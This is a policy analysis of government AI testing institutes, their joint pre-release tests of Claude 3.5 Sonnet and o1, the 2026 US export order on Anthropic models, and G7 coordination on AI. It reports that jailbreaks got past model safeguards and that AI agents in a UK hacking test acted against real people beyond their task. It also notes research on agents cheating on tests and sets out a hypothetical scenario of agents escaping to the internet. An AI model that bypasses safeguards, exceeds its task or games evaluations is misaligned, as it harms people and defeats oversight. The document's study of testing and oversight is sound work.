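Government institutes that test AI models carry out much of the technical cooperation between these countries. In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested two American models shortly before their release. That November, ten governments formed the Network so that their institutes could compare methods. The American institute has since changed its name twice, and its job now includes defending American technology against foreign regulation. It still works with Britain and the Network, but it seems to have published no joint test of an unreleased American model since December 2024.

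### How an institute tests a model

Companies take part voluntarily. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has no legal power to demand a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, and its American counterpart also relies on agreements with developers. In 2024 the two institutes' tests went roughly like this:

1. **Access.** The developer lets the testers use the model for a limited time before release.
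2. **Question sets.** The model answers questions in fields like biology. Another model usually grades the answers, and a person who knows the correct ones checks them.
3. **Agent tasks.** The model gets software tools and a job to do in a virtual environment, and works until it finishes or runs out of steps.
4. **Expert attempts to draw out dangerous abilities.** Scientists watch the model at work and probe what it can do. Other specialists try to get it to answer requests that it should refuse.
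5. **Comparison.** The testers measure the model against earlier ones to see what is new.
6. **Report.** The developer receives the findings before it releases the model.

A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. The version of OpenAI's o1 that the institutes received had trouble using software tools and formatting its output. The testers rewrote their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, a version better suited to using tools might still have scored higher on many tests.

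Government testers can call on specialists whom a private testing firm would struggle to hire. For o1, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency helped the American institute with the hacking tests. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests. But the institutes set no pass mark and cannot stop a release. If a company has set its own thresholds, those determine what happens after a bad result.

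Testing can also cause harm. In August 2026 UK AISI reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. The testers had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and changed how it designs them. By 1 October it could resume most of its testing.

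### The American institute and the agreement with Britain

Vice President Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute during the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, and the Biden administration placed it inside NIST. According to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, the institute's first budget was $10 million and Elizabeth Kelly became its director in February 2024.

In April 2024 the United States and Britain agreed to cooperate on research and carry out at least one joint safety test, according to The Verge's *US and UK will work together to test AI models*. IT Pro's *Anthropic’s Claude 3.5 Sonnet AI model* reports that Britain tested the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June and shared the results with the Americans. In August the American institute signed its own agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave it access to their models before and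 after release.

### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The first full joint test covered an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. The second covered o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. The two institutes ran separate tests on each model and published the results together.

The institutes tested the models on hacking, biology, and software and AI development. For Claude, they also tested how well the safeguards held up against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They compared the upgraded Claude with its previous version and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, and they compared o1 with all four.

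The table gives the scores from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and the report on o1. Each cell lists the new model's score first, followed by the score of the best comparison model.

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% / 35% | 45% / 35% |
| "Apprentice"-level tasks from a set of 47 hacking challenges | UK | 36% / 29% | 36% / 46% |
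| Improving a machine learning model, where 100% is the most that people have achieved | US | 57% / 48% | 48% / 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% / 64% | 50% / 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% / 35% | 57% / 58% |

The institutes found no sudden jump in dangerous ability. Claude was somewhat better than earlier models at most tasks, and o1 was roughly level with them, except that it was somewhat better at cryptography. On multiple-choice questions about biology research, Claude did about as well as the other models but much worse than human experts on most of the questions. When the American testers gave it specialist biology software, it improved and sometimes beat the experts. A model's abilities therefore depend partly on the tools people connect to it, including tools that appear after the test. UK AISI kept its own biology results secret.

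Most of the publicly known jailbreaks that the American testers tried on Claude got past its safeguards, and the British testers found that they could routinely get past them too. Anthropic released the model anyway. NIST rightly noted that developers have other ways to prevent misuse and that this result could not settle how risky the model was. But neither government had said beforehand what result would be unacceptable, so it is hard to see what finding would have obliged Anthropic to wait.

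The institutes published the results four weeks after Claude's release and 13 days after o1's. They still disclosed far more about an American model than any government had before.

### Why the scores disagreed

The American institute found o1 clearly better at hacking than earlier models, while the British institute found it clearly worse. Both findings can be right, because the institutes used different tasks. All the American challenges were public, while 32 of the 47 British ones were private. The published British score also covers only one level of difficulty. Public challenges are easier to repeat, but their solutions may have been in a model's training data.

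The numbers were also small. In the American test, o1 solved 18 challenges and the best comparison model solved 14. Three of o1's successes were cryptography problems that no other model had solved, so a set with less cryptography could have removed most of its lead.

The two reports also give different top scores for the same four models. The o1 test used these models for comparison, and all four had already been included in the Claude test, where none scored above 36 percent on the British hacking tasks. A month later, the best of them scored 46 percent on a set of challenges that the institutes described in the same way. On the American machine learning tasks, the top score among the four fell from 57 to 49 percent.

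The published summaries do not explain these changes. One likely cause is the software the testers built around the models, which they had adapted for o1. Ordinary variation between runs may also account for some of the change. If a law had required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 40 percent on the British tasks, none of these models would have needed them in November, but at least one would have in December. Governments that want thresholds like those ministers discussed in Seoul therefore have to agree on the test set-up as well as the score.

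### From the Safety Institute to CAISI

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the American institute as CAISI in June 2025. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out its current mandate. CAISI is the industry's main government contact for testing. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of abilities that could threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses models from rival countries, including for backdoors. Its task abroad is to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

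The longer name in that title comes from the centre's second renaming. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The government now prefers "super intelligence". Most of the centre's published work still carries the name CAISI.

The mandate does not mention loss of human control, and the word "demonstrable" makes it harder to justify work on dangers not yet seen in practice. But CAISI's researchers have studied how AI agents cheat on tests, which is directly relevant to whether people can trust and control them. After the hacking incidents of summer 2026, the centre also published advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing. Its technical staff seem to have a broader view of risk than the mandate suggests.

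In 2026 CAISI agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, assess them afterwards and conduct joint research. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's instructions. CAISI can therefore test models from more developers than the Safety Institute could in 2024, when it had agreements only with Anthropic and OpenAI.

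Outsiders now learn less about the results, though. In NIST's list of CAISI releases, all the assessments of named models published since June 2025 are of Chinese models, from developers such as DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot AI. CAISI presumably reports to American companies in private. This protects commercial and security secrets, but allies and journalists can no longer compare the government's findings with what the companies have published, as they could for o1.

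### Whether the British and Americans still test together

The clearest recent case of joint testing is Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Moonshot AI released it on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July, after which it could not be recalled. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of its hacking abilities on 23 July, which gave defenders a few days' warning.

According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The simulation was easier than a real attack because nobody was defending the network. The testers also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such attacks.

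Joint work on Chinese models is politically easy, since both governments want the information and no American company's secrets are at risk. Unreleased American models are more sensitive. Both institutes test them, and Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes partnerships with both governments. But a test is joint only if the institutes plan the work together and compare results, so testing by both institutes is not necessarily joint.

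In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the American government had tested them. A senior official justified the request by saying that the developers were American and that the government treated every new frontier model the same way. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the request also appeared to cover models released on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5.

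The administration dropped the request within weeks, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days. Even a short delay matters when companies release models every few weeks. If American officials have to finish before British ones start, the two institutes cannot test a model together as they did with o1.

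### The Network's founding and its three exercises

The Commerce and State departments hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China and India are not members.

The members have run three joint testing exercises. Unlike the tests of Claude and o1, these exercises are mainly meant to find out how institutes in different countries can test a model in the same way.

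| Exercise | What the institutes tested | Leaders | United States among the participants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B: academic knowledge, invented facts, use of several languages | US, UK, Singapore | Yes |
| February 2025 | Two open-weight models in ten languages: response to harmful requests | Singapore, Japan, UK | No |
| July 2025 | A mix of open and closed models acting as agents: data leaks, fraud, hacking | UK, Singapore, Japan | No |

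Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first joint test as a "proof-of-concept", meant to begin working out how to run international tests. The institutes found that small differences in method could change the results, as could the techniques used to make a large model cheaper to run. These techniques can make a copy of the model slightly less accurate, so two laboratories can test different versions without realising it.

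For the second exercise, the members translated more than 6,000 prompts into languages that included French, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. The strength of a model's safeguards varied with the language and the kind of harm. How often human reviewers agreed with the AI models that graded the answers also varied. A literal translation could turn a dangerous question into an odd one, so testers needed people who knew the local culture as well as the language. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes the aim as a better shared way to test models across many languages.

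The third exercise tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led on hacking. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The institutes took their tasks from public test collections. They focused on methodological problems rather than ranking the models because agent testing was so new.

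Agents are harder to test consistently than chatbots. Testers can mark a chatbot's answer, but an agent may take hundreds of steps, and its success depends on its tools, its time limit and the number of attempts it is allowed. Kimi K3 finished the simulated attack once in ten attempts. If its true success rate was one in ten, an institute that tried only once would probably have reported that the model could not do it. An agent can also reach the right result in an unsafe way, for example by passing a customer's data to the wrong person while completing a refund, so testers have to check its steps as well as the outcome.

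Shared software removes some of these differences. UK AISI offers its testing program, Inspect, for free, and several other national institutes and independent testers use it, including in the United States. Two institutes that use Inspect can still choose different settings, but each can see what the other did.

Every member of the Network except the United States took part in the second and third exercises. The members published the second on 10 February 2025, three weeks after Trump returned to office, which suggests a political reason for the American absence. The United States does not seem to have explained its absence, and the administration was then still deciding what to do with the American institute.

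### The new name and the British coordinator

American participation recovered in December 2025, when CAISI hosted the members in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. At that meeting the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain took on the new role of coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the change is meant to keep the science of testing in step with AI. The coordinator helps shape the work and has led the writing of shared guidance, but it has no authority over the other members.

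CAISI explains its participation more in terms of national interest. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the goal as practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". NIST also names CAISI as the Network's founder, although the Biden administration set up the Network in November 2024, before CAISI had that name. The Trump administration was therefore taking credit for its predecessor's work, which suggests that it did not plan to leave the Network.

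### What the members agree on

In February 2026 the Network published the results of the San Diego discussions. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement, which mostly amount to good scientific practice:

- Decide what a test is for before designing it.
- Describe the methods well enough for others to repeat the test.
- Match the set-up to the purpose. Finding the most a model can do requires different settings from finding out how it behaves in ordinary use.
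- Check the quality of the results, for instance by reading transcripts of what the model did.
- Report each test separately.
- Write the main findings so that non-specialists can understand them.
- State how uncertain the results are, and make the test conditions realistic.
- Consider different languages and cultures.

These points would have helped in 2024. A reader comparing the summaries on Claude and o1 cannot tell why the comparison models' scores changed, and the second point is that testers should explain choices of that kind. But none of the eight points covers what a government or company should do with the results.

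The members also listed five questions they could not settle. They met again in July 2026 in Seoul, where they presented papers on three of the questions.

| Open question in February 2026 | Answer proposed by July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Should testers start from a theory of how an ability could lead to real harm? | None |
| What should testers do first when time and money are short? | France: work out which decision the test will inform, then begin with quick tests |
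| What should testers publish? | Canada: as much as possible, apart from details that would help attackers or spoil the test |
| How flexible should templates for reports be? | None |
| How should testers examine a whole AI system as well as the model inside it? | Singapore: build realistic environments, and measure how the system reaches its results |

In Seoul the Network also completed its first best-practice guide, for independent organisations that test models. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers how to choose a test, keep settings and scoring comparable, bring out a model's abilities and keep useful records. It builds on a NIST document that CAISI drafted. The members plan further guidance, particularly on agents. They do not seem to have run a fourth joint exercise.

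### A retreat, or the price of keeping the United States in

Critics can reasonably see the change from "safety" to "measurement" as a retreat. Many measurements of AI have nothing to do with danger, such as how well a model writes advertisements. A measurement network could therefore score models without asking whether they could hurt people, which a safety network has to ask. The first open question, whether a test should start from a theory of harm, supports this reading. Ministers in Seoul wanted thresholds for severe risk in 2024, and institutes that have not agreed on that question are poorly placed to supply them. The British announcement of the new name also devoted more words to public trust and the adoption of AI than to any particular risk.

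The other reading is that the members dropped "safety" from the group's name to keep the United States, which has the most important developers, in the group. The timing fits this reading, since the Americans were missing from two exercises under the old name and then hosted the meeting that changed it. They have since contributed one of the Network's most useful documents. Britain had already replaced "safety" with "security" in its own institute's name, so it may have had little objection to the change. UK AISI presents the new name as a sign of commitment to rigorous evidence, but as the Network's coordinator it would be expected to describe the change favourably.

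The second reading has more evidence, mainly because the work changed less than the name. The November 2024 pilot was already a test of methods, and the members have written about the same problems since. It also makes sense to agree on how to measure before agreeing on limits, as the shifting scores of 2024 show. But the Network has kept American expertise without gaining any right of access to American models. Britain was its coordinator in September 2026, yet the White House still asked companies to keep new models from British testers.

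If the members want to return to some of the work their old name implied, the question about theories of harm is the obvious place to start. CAISI may already be doing so. It has asked for public comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring "uplift", which is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something. Uplift matters for safety because it shows whether a model helps a novice succeed or only repeats what is in a textbook.

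### Partnerships without Washington

Other members also work together in pairs. South Korea and Singapore tested whether AI agents leak sensitive data during ordinary office and customer service tasks, according to Singapore AISI's *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. Such work needs no American approval because the institutes can use models already on the market.

Canada and Britain renewed their partnership on AI security in London on 13 October 2026, two days after the Telegraph reported that British testers could again see new American models early. The partnership dates from May 2024, so it was not simply a reaction to the White House's request. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) sets out three areas of work:

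- **Standards.** The two countries will develop compatible standards for AI security and look for areas where common international ones would help.
- **Information.** They will share more about AI risks, with sensitive reports going through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand.
- **Technical work.** Their institutes will regularly exchange findings on frontier models and testing methods. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests.

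The promise on tests is weak because the word "explore" does not commit either side to run one. The information sharing may be more useful, since an institute that finds a serious flaw could warn its partner within days, while a joint report can take weeks. Using the Five Eyes also gives the United States some connection to the arrangement, although it is not a party.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that UK AISI should rely less on early access and put more effort into areas such as verification technology and support for private testing firms. This is a sensible precaution, and much of it would suit Canada too. It would not replace early access, because a tester who first sees a model on release day cannot warn the developer in time to change it.

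## Allied access to American models and G7 emergency coordination

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred all foreigners from using Anthropic's two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Allies had until then mostly discussed with Washington whether American models were safe enough to release, but now they also had to worry about whether they could use them. The G7 leaders discussed access when they met in Évian three days later, but signed very little on it. By October their digital ministers were considering a high-level group for AI emergencies.

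### The order of 12 June

Three days after Anthropic launched the two models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent its chief executive, Dario Amodei, a letter ordering the company to suspend exports of the models and keep foreign nationals from using them, wherever they lived. American export law has long treated giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so such an order can apply to a French engineer in California as well as a bank in Paris.

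The administration feared that intelligence services in countries like China and Russia could get the models, and that people could use them for cyberattacks, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). According to Anthropic, the government's more specific complaint was that a jailbreak could bypass the safeguard meant to stop people from using Fable to find software flaws for attacks.

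Anthropic replied that the jailbreak it had been shown had uncovered only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". It warned that applying the same standard widely could "essentially halt" new frontier models. The 2024 tests partly support this warning, because British and American testers routinely got past the safeguards of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If one jailbreak were enough to bar a model, few models would pass. But a jailbreak matters more in a model that is very good at hacking, and the government had no published standard for weighing that difference.

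The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Allied governments and companies had no warning.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. A single department could therefore cut off users worldwide in a day. Some accounts, including Kirton's *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (2026), instead describe the measure as an executive order by Trump.

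### How access came back

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

*Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, quotes Lutnick's second letter. Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models, to report malicious activity to the government, and to work with it on standards and releases for these models "and future models". In return, it no longer needed a licence to export the models. Allies had no part in this settlement, although it determined when their citizens could use the models again.

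OpenAI faced a milder intervention in the same weeks. At the government's request, it delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 and gave the model only to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

Trump's order of 2 June asked developers only for voluntary early access, for up to 30 days before release. After 12 June, every American developer knew that the government could use export controls against a company that released a model officials considered unsafe, which made the request harder to refuse.

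### The companies at Évian

The G7 leaders met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while both models were still switched off. On the last day they held a working session with about a dozen technology executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to Kirton of the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, this was only the second time company representatives had joined a formal session of a G7 summit. The first was a meeting with internet executives at Deauville in 2011.

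Kirton thought two shocks had made the session necessary. The leaders had learned from Anthropic's earlier Mythos model how vulnerable their computer systems were, and then from the order of 12 June that they could lose access to the best American models.

France also invited AI companies from every other G7 member and one from India. In *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, Bitter (2026) interprets the guest list as a sign that the other members did not want to depend on the United States. ABC News (2026) made a similar point in its headline, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*.

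The main idea under discussion was a "trusted partners" scheme to give countries outside the United States access to advanced American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Among the executives, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a coalition led by the United States, while Altman proposed an international forum for testing.

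These proposals deal with different problems. A coalition could settle in advance which countries count as allies, so that the next order aimed at Russia or China would not also shut out Canada, but its leader would still decide who belongs. A testing forum could let allies see the evidence that a model is dangerous, which they could not do in June, but it would not give them access to the model. An ally would need both arrangements to be reasonably secure.

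All three companies also had a commercial interest in reliable access for foreign customers. According to *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power* (Li, 2026), the companies came to the summit asking for global rules while American strategic interests were increasingly shaping those rules.

### What the leaders signed

The leaders unanimously adopted nine statements, none of them mainly about AI. In his closing remarks, transcribed in *G7* (2026), French President Macron listed their subjects as geopolitics, cancer, Ebola, international partnerships, critical minerals, economic growth, migrant smuggling, drug trafficking and the safety of children online.

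The passage on frontier models is one paragraph in the G7 statement on growth, which Egypt, Kenya and South Korea also supported. In it the leaders made three requests:

- Finance ministers and central bank governors should discuss the opportunities and risks of AI with financial supervisors, banks and technology companies, including its effects on productivity and jobs.
- The G7's group of financial cyber experts should share more information "as appropriate" and identify good practice.
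- Cybersecurity agencies should talk more with the relevant G7 groups.

In their paragraph on frontier AI, the leaders treated it mostly as a problem for the financial system. They did not mention access to models, trusted partners, testing before release or loss of control. The financial risk is real, since a model that finds software flaws can find them in banks' software, but it was not what had alarmed the allies that week.

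Bitter also reports that the leaders at Évian agreed to share data, have "impartial evaluations" and use common standards when assessing AI models and "algorithmic systems". This would be a large step if it applied to frontier models, but Bitter does not say which statement it comes from, and it is not in the growth statement. The most likely source is the call on a safer digital space for minors, because "algorithmic systems" is a common term for the software that chooses what people see on social media. In that case, the leaders agreed to compare evidence on how chatbots and recommendation systems affect children. This would be useful, but it would not give a British or Japanese institute a new claim to test a model's hacking ability.

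Macron described a more ambitious agreement to the press. He said that democracies had to keep frontier models away from authoritarian regimes and people who threaten their security, but that "the answer cannot be a lack of cooperation between democracies". He said the participants had agreed to build a platform over the following months for setting common standards and sharing what they learned about security, and that ministers would finish the work in September. The platform does not appear in the growth statement's paragraph on AI, so the evidence that the United States agreed to it is Macron's own account as host.

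The G7 was much more specific in its declaration on critical minerals, which has an annex with 195 projects worth €64 billion.

### What became of the trusted partners

Macron expected progress within weeks on wider access to American models. Access did return within two weeks, but this was because Anthropic settled with the Commerce Department. No trusted-partners scheme for allied countries seems to have opened since. The only "trusted" users the government is known to have approved in June were American organisations.

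Lifting the controls probably took away much of the urgency. Once a German company could use Fable 5 like any other customer, its government had less reason to spend months negotiating a list of partners. The United States had little reason to hurry either, because a formal scheme would have limited its freedom to issue another order.

The problem recurred in September, when the White House made a short-lived request to keep new models from Britain's testing institute. Britain probably has the strongest claim to be trusted of any partner, since its institute had tested American models for more than two years. A written scheme would have given Britain terms it could have cited against the request.

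### The chair's statement of 20 October

G7 digital ministers met online on 20 October, with the United States and the OECD taking part. France, as chair, then issued a statement on the security of frontier models. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) summarises the statement from the Japanese government's provisional translation.

France divided the risks into two groups. The first covers cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control. The second covers malicious people using AI for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. The ministers had already named these kinds of misuse in their G7 declaration of May, but not loss of control. France may have added loss of control partly because of the summer's hacking incidents.

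According to the statement, the ministers discussed what developers could do to manage these risks at every stage, including before a model goes on the market. France also recorded that the members needed to coordinate how they identify risks and share information about incidents. It suggested using existing work, such as the Network of testing institutes, the Hiroshima reporting framework, the OECD's working party on AI and the international standards bodies. Developers and independent experts would cooperate voluntarily.

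The newest idea is a dedicated high-level group to connect the different parts of the G7, including when a serious and fast-moving development with a frontier model affects several fields at once. The ministers did not set it up. France wrote only that members had been able to consider several ways to strengthen coordination, including this group. Because France's text is a chair's statement, it does not show that the United States accepted the wording on loss of control or favours the group.

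### A hypothetical emergency

In a footnote, France listed four existing G7 channels that deal with parts of the problem. A hypothetical case shows how they might work together.

Suppose that on a Friday night an American developer discovers that AI agents in one of its tests have reached the open internet. The agents are exploiting a previously unknown flaw they found in software that banks use to send payments. Payments start to fail in Italy and Canada, and nobody there knows why yet.

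| Channel | What it could do | What it would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Working Group: national cybersecurity agencies and centres | Trace the flaw, share signs of the attack and help banks to close it | Knowledge of whether the agents are still running |
| Cyber Expert Group: cyber experts from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities | Judge whether banks can keep payments going | A view of hospitals, power companies and other possible targets |
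| Ise-Shima Cyber Group: part of the foreign ministers' work | Discuss whether a hostile state is responsible | The developer's explanation, until someone passes it on |
| Digital and Technology Working Group | Ask what the model can do and whether similar models could do the same | Authority over banks or networks |

The response could go wrong even if each channel did its own job well. Cybersecurity agencies would want to publish a warning immediately so that other users could disconnect the software. Financial officials might ask them to wait a few hours to prevent a rush to withdraw money. Diplomats who had not heard from the developer might be preparing to accuse Russia. Someone would have to decide which of these comes first, but none of the four channels is responsible for doing so.

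A high-level group could hear the developer's account once and pass it to everyone. It could agree on when to warn the public, and the other members could ask the United States to make sure the developer had stopped the agents. To do this, its members would need the authority to speak for several ministries. 春夏冬 points out that Japan would have to settle how its own ministries coordinate before it could take part from the start.

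The American government would probably hear from the developer first, and such a group could not make it alert the other members without binding rules. Leaders and their envoys can already call each other, so the group would mainly save time, perhaps the first six or twelve hours. That could still be valuable when AI agents work much faster than people do. Members would also benefit from practising together beforehand. The ministers have not yet settled who would sit on the group, who could call a meeting, or how serious an event would have to be to justify one.

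### Canada's technology stability board

Canada wants a more permanent arrangement. In mid-September Prime Minister Mark Carney said a global "technology stability" body modelled on the Financial Stability Board would make sense. On 22 September his AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had discussed such a board with G7 counterparts that day and with other G20 countries the week before. The board would evaluate AI models before their release, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

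Carney knows the model well, having chaired the Financial Stability Board for seven years. The G20 set up the board in 2009, after the financial crisis, to monitor risks to the global financial system. Its members include finance ministries, central banks and regulators, and it has no legal power over them. It issues recommendations, and the members review each other's progress.

The Financial Stability Board leaves the inspection of individual banks to national supervisors. An AI board based on it would therefore go beyond its example if it evaluated each model itself. It would need technical staff, secure computers and early access to models, nearly all of them from American companies. A closer copy would set common methods and leave the testing to national institutes. This would be easier for the United States to accept, but it would overlap heavily with the Network.

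The US government does not seem to have answered the Canadian proposal directly, but it already opposed new oversight bodies for AI. The October statement is consistent with that position, since it relies on existing organisations and mentions a coordinating group only as a possibility.

Carney has continued to raise the subject. In November, Canada signed the Paris Call, whose signatories want advanced AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all" (Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026)). This wording makes access a shared goal alongside safety. Nine days later, Carney warned that the lack of global governance of AI was an "enormous risk" (Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026)).

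### American agreements on supply chains

The United States has been much more interested in agreements on the inputs to AI, above all Pax Silica. In November 2026 it also led a nine-government accord on AI supply chains.

These agreements suit Washington because each side has something the other needs. The Netherlands, for instance, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the United States designs most of the chips that train frontier models. The agreements also fit the administration's wish to sell American technology abroad without creating an international overseer. But a country with a secure supply of chips may still not know whether it will be able to use next year's best model, or whether anyone has tested it properly.

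When the Pax Silica summit opened in Washington on 25 June, foreigners were still barred from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On the second day, the government reopened Mythos 5, but only to some American users.

### American leadership or less dependence

The best argument for American leadership is that only the American government can act early on most frontier models. It can talk to a developer before release, and in June it stopped two models within a day. The G7's seven governments would not have moved that fast together. If a model really could help an intelligence service attack power grids, allies would want somebody to be able to stop it, and they would benefit too.

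Kirton adds that the United States needs its allies, because it cannot protect its own networks or stay ahead of China without information from them, and because its companies would rather deal with one G7 approach than with eight sets of national rules. On this view, the allies should accept American leadership and use their value as partners to influence it.

The June order also shows the problems with relying on that power. The US government treated allies the same as adversaries, gave them no notice and restored their access through a deal they had no part in. It published no test that could be applied to other models. Allied defenders also lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems, while anyone planning an attack could turn to other models. The United States could also use its power to protect allies from a dangerous model against them in a trade dispute, though there is no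 evidence that this was the motive in June.

Europeans and Canadians have good reason to want less dependence on American models, but no quick way to achieve it. Bitter lists the EU's InvestAI programme, France's PROQCIMA, Britain's ProQure and Italy's signature of the Volta Declaration as steps towards independence, worth hundreds of billions of dollars in all. PROQCIMA is for building quantum computers, which will not replace a frontier language model in the next few years. Data centres are more useful, unless they run rented American models.

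A government that wants a model nobody can switch off can download one, but this reduces safety. The safeguards of the Chinese model Kimi K3, for example, did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. If fear of American orders pushes allies towards downloadable models, export controls could leave those allies with weaker protection against misuse.

For the next few years, written terms of access would probably help allies more than trying to become independent of American models. The United States could keep its emergency power and still promise to give notice before restricting a model, to share the evidence with allied testing institutes, and to exempt those institutes and the operators of critical infrastructure. The allies would have to show that they can protect the models from thieves and spies. Their own investment in AI would strengthen their negotiating position long before it produced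 a competitor to Anthropic.

### The American presidency in 2027

The United States takes over the G7 presidency from France at the start of 2027. It does not seem to have published an AI agenda for its presidency. It will inherit Macron's platform for cooperation between democracies and the option of a high-level group, and as chair it can develop either or let both lapse.

The group probably has a better chance than Canada's board because it would connect existing channels, require no new institution and not judge American models. The administration could also present it as protection against cyberattacks, which it has taken seriously since Mythos. The board looks much less likely under an American chair, at least if it evaluates models itself. When the United States last held the presidency, in 2020, it joined the Global Partnership on AI only after securing limits on what that body could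 do.

France chairs the G7 until the end of December, so the allies have until then to get the details of the group into a text. The United States then takes the chair, and if it restricts another American model, it will also decide whether the G7 meets to discuss the restriction.

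## Whether governments kept their G7 and summit commitments

The United States has received full marks for most of the G7 promises on AI checked by the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto. The group, a network of scholars, students and professionals, has published compliance reports every year since 1996. But it has mostly looked at promises about jobs, small firms and energy, and it gives credit for activity whether or not the activity achieved anything. Other evidence suggests that American AI policy since 2023 has depended much more on who was president than on what the country had signed.

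### How the Toronto group scores a promise

G7 leaders make far more promises than volunteers can follow: 653 at Hiroshima in 2023, 469 in Apulia, Italy, in 2024, and 148 at Kananaskis in 2025. The group selects 20 from each summit to reflect the main subjects on the agenda. Its analysts define the important words in each promise and decide what would count as strong or weak action. They then search official documents and news reports for what the seven countries and the EU did over roughly the next year. Each member gets one of three scores:

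- **+1** for full compliance
- **0** for partial compliance or work in progress
- **−1** for doing too little to count, or for acting against the promise

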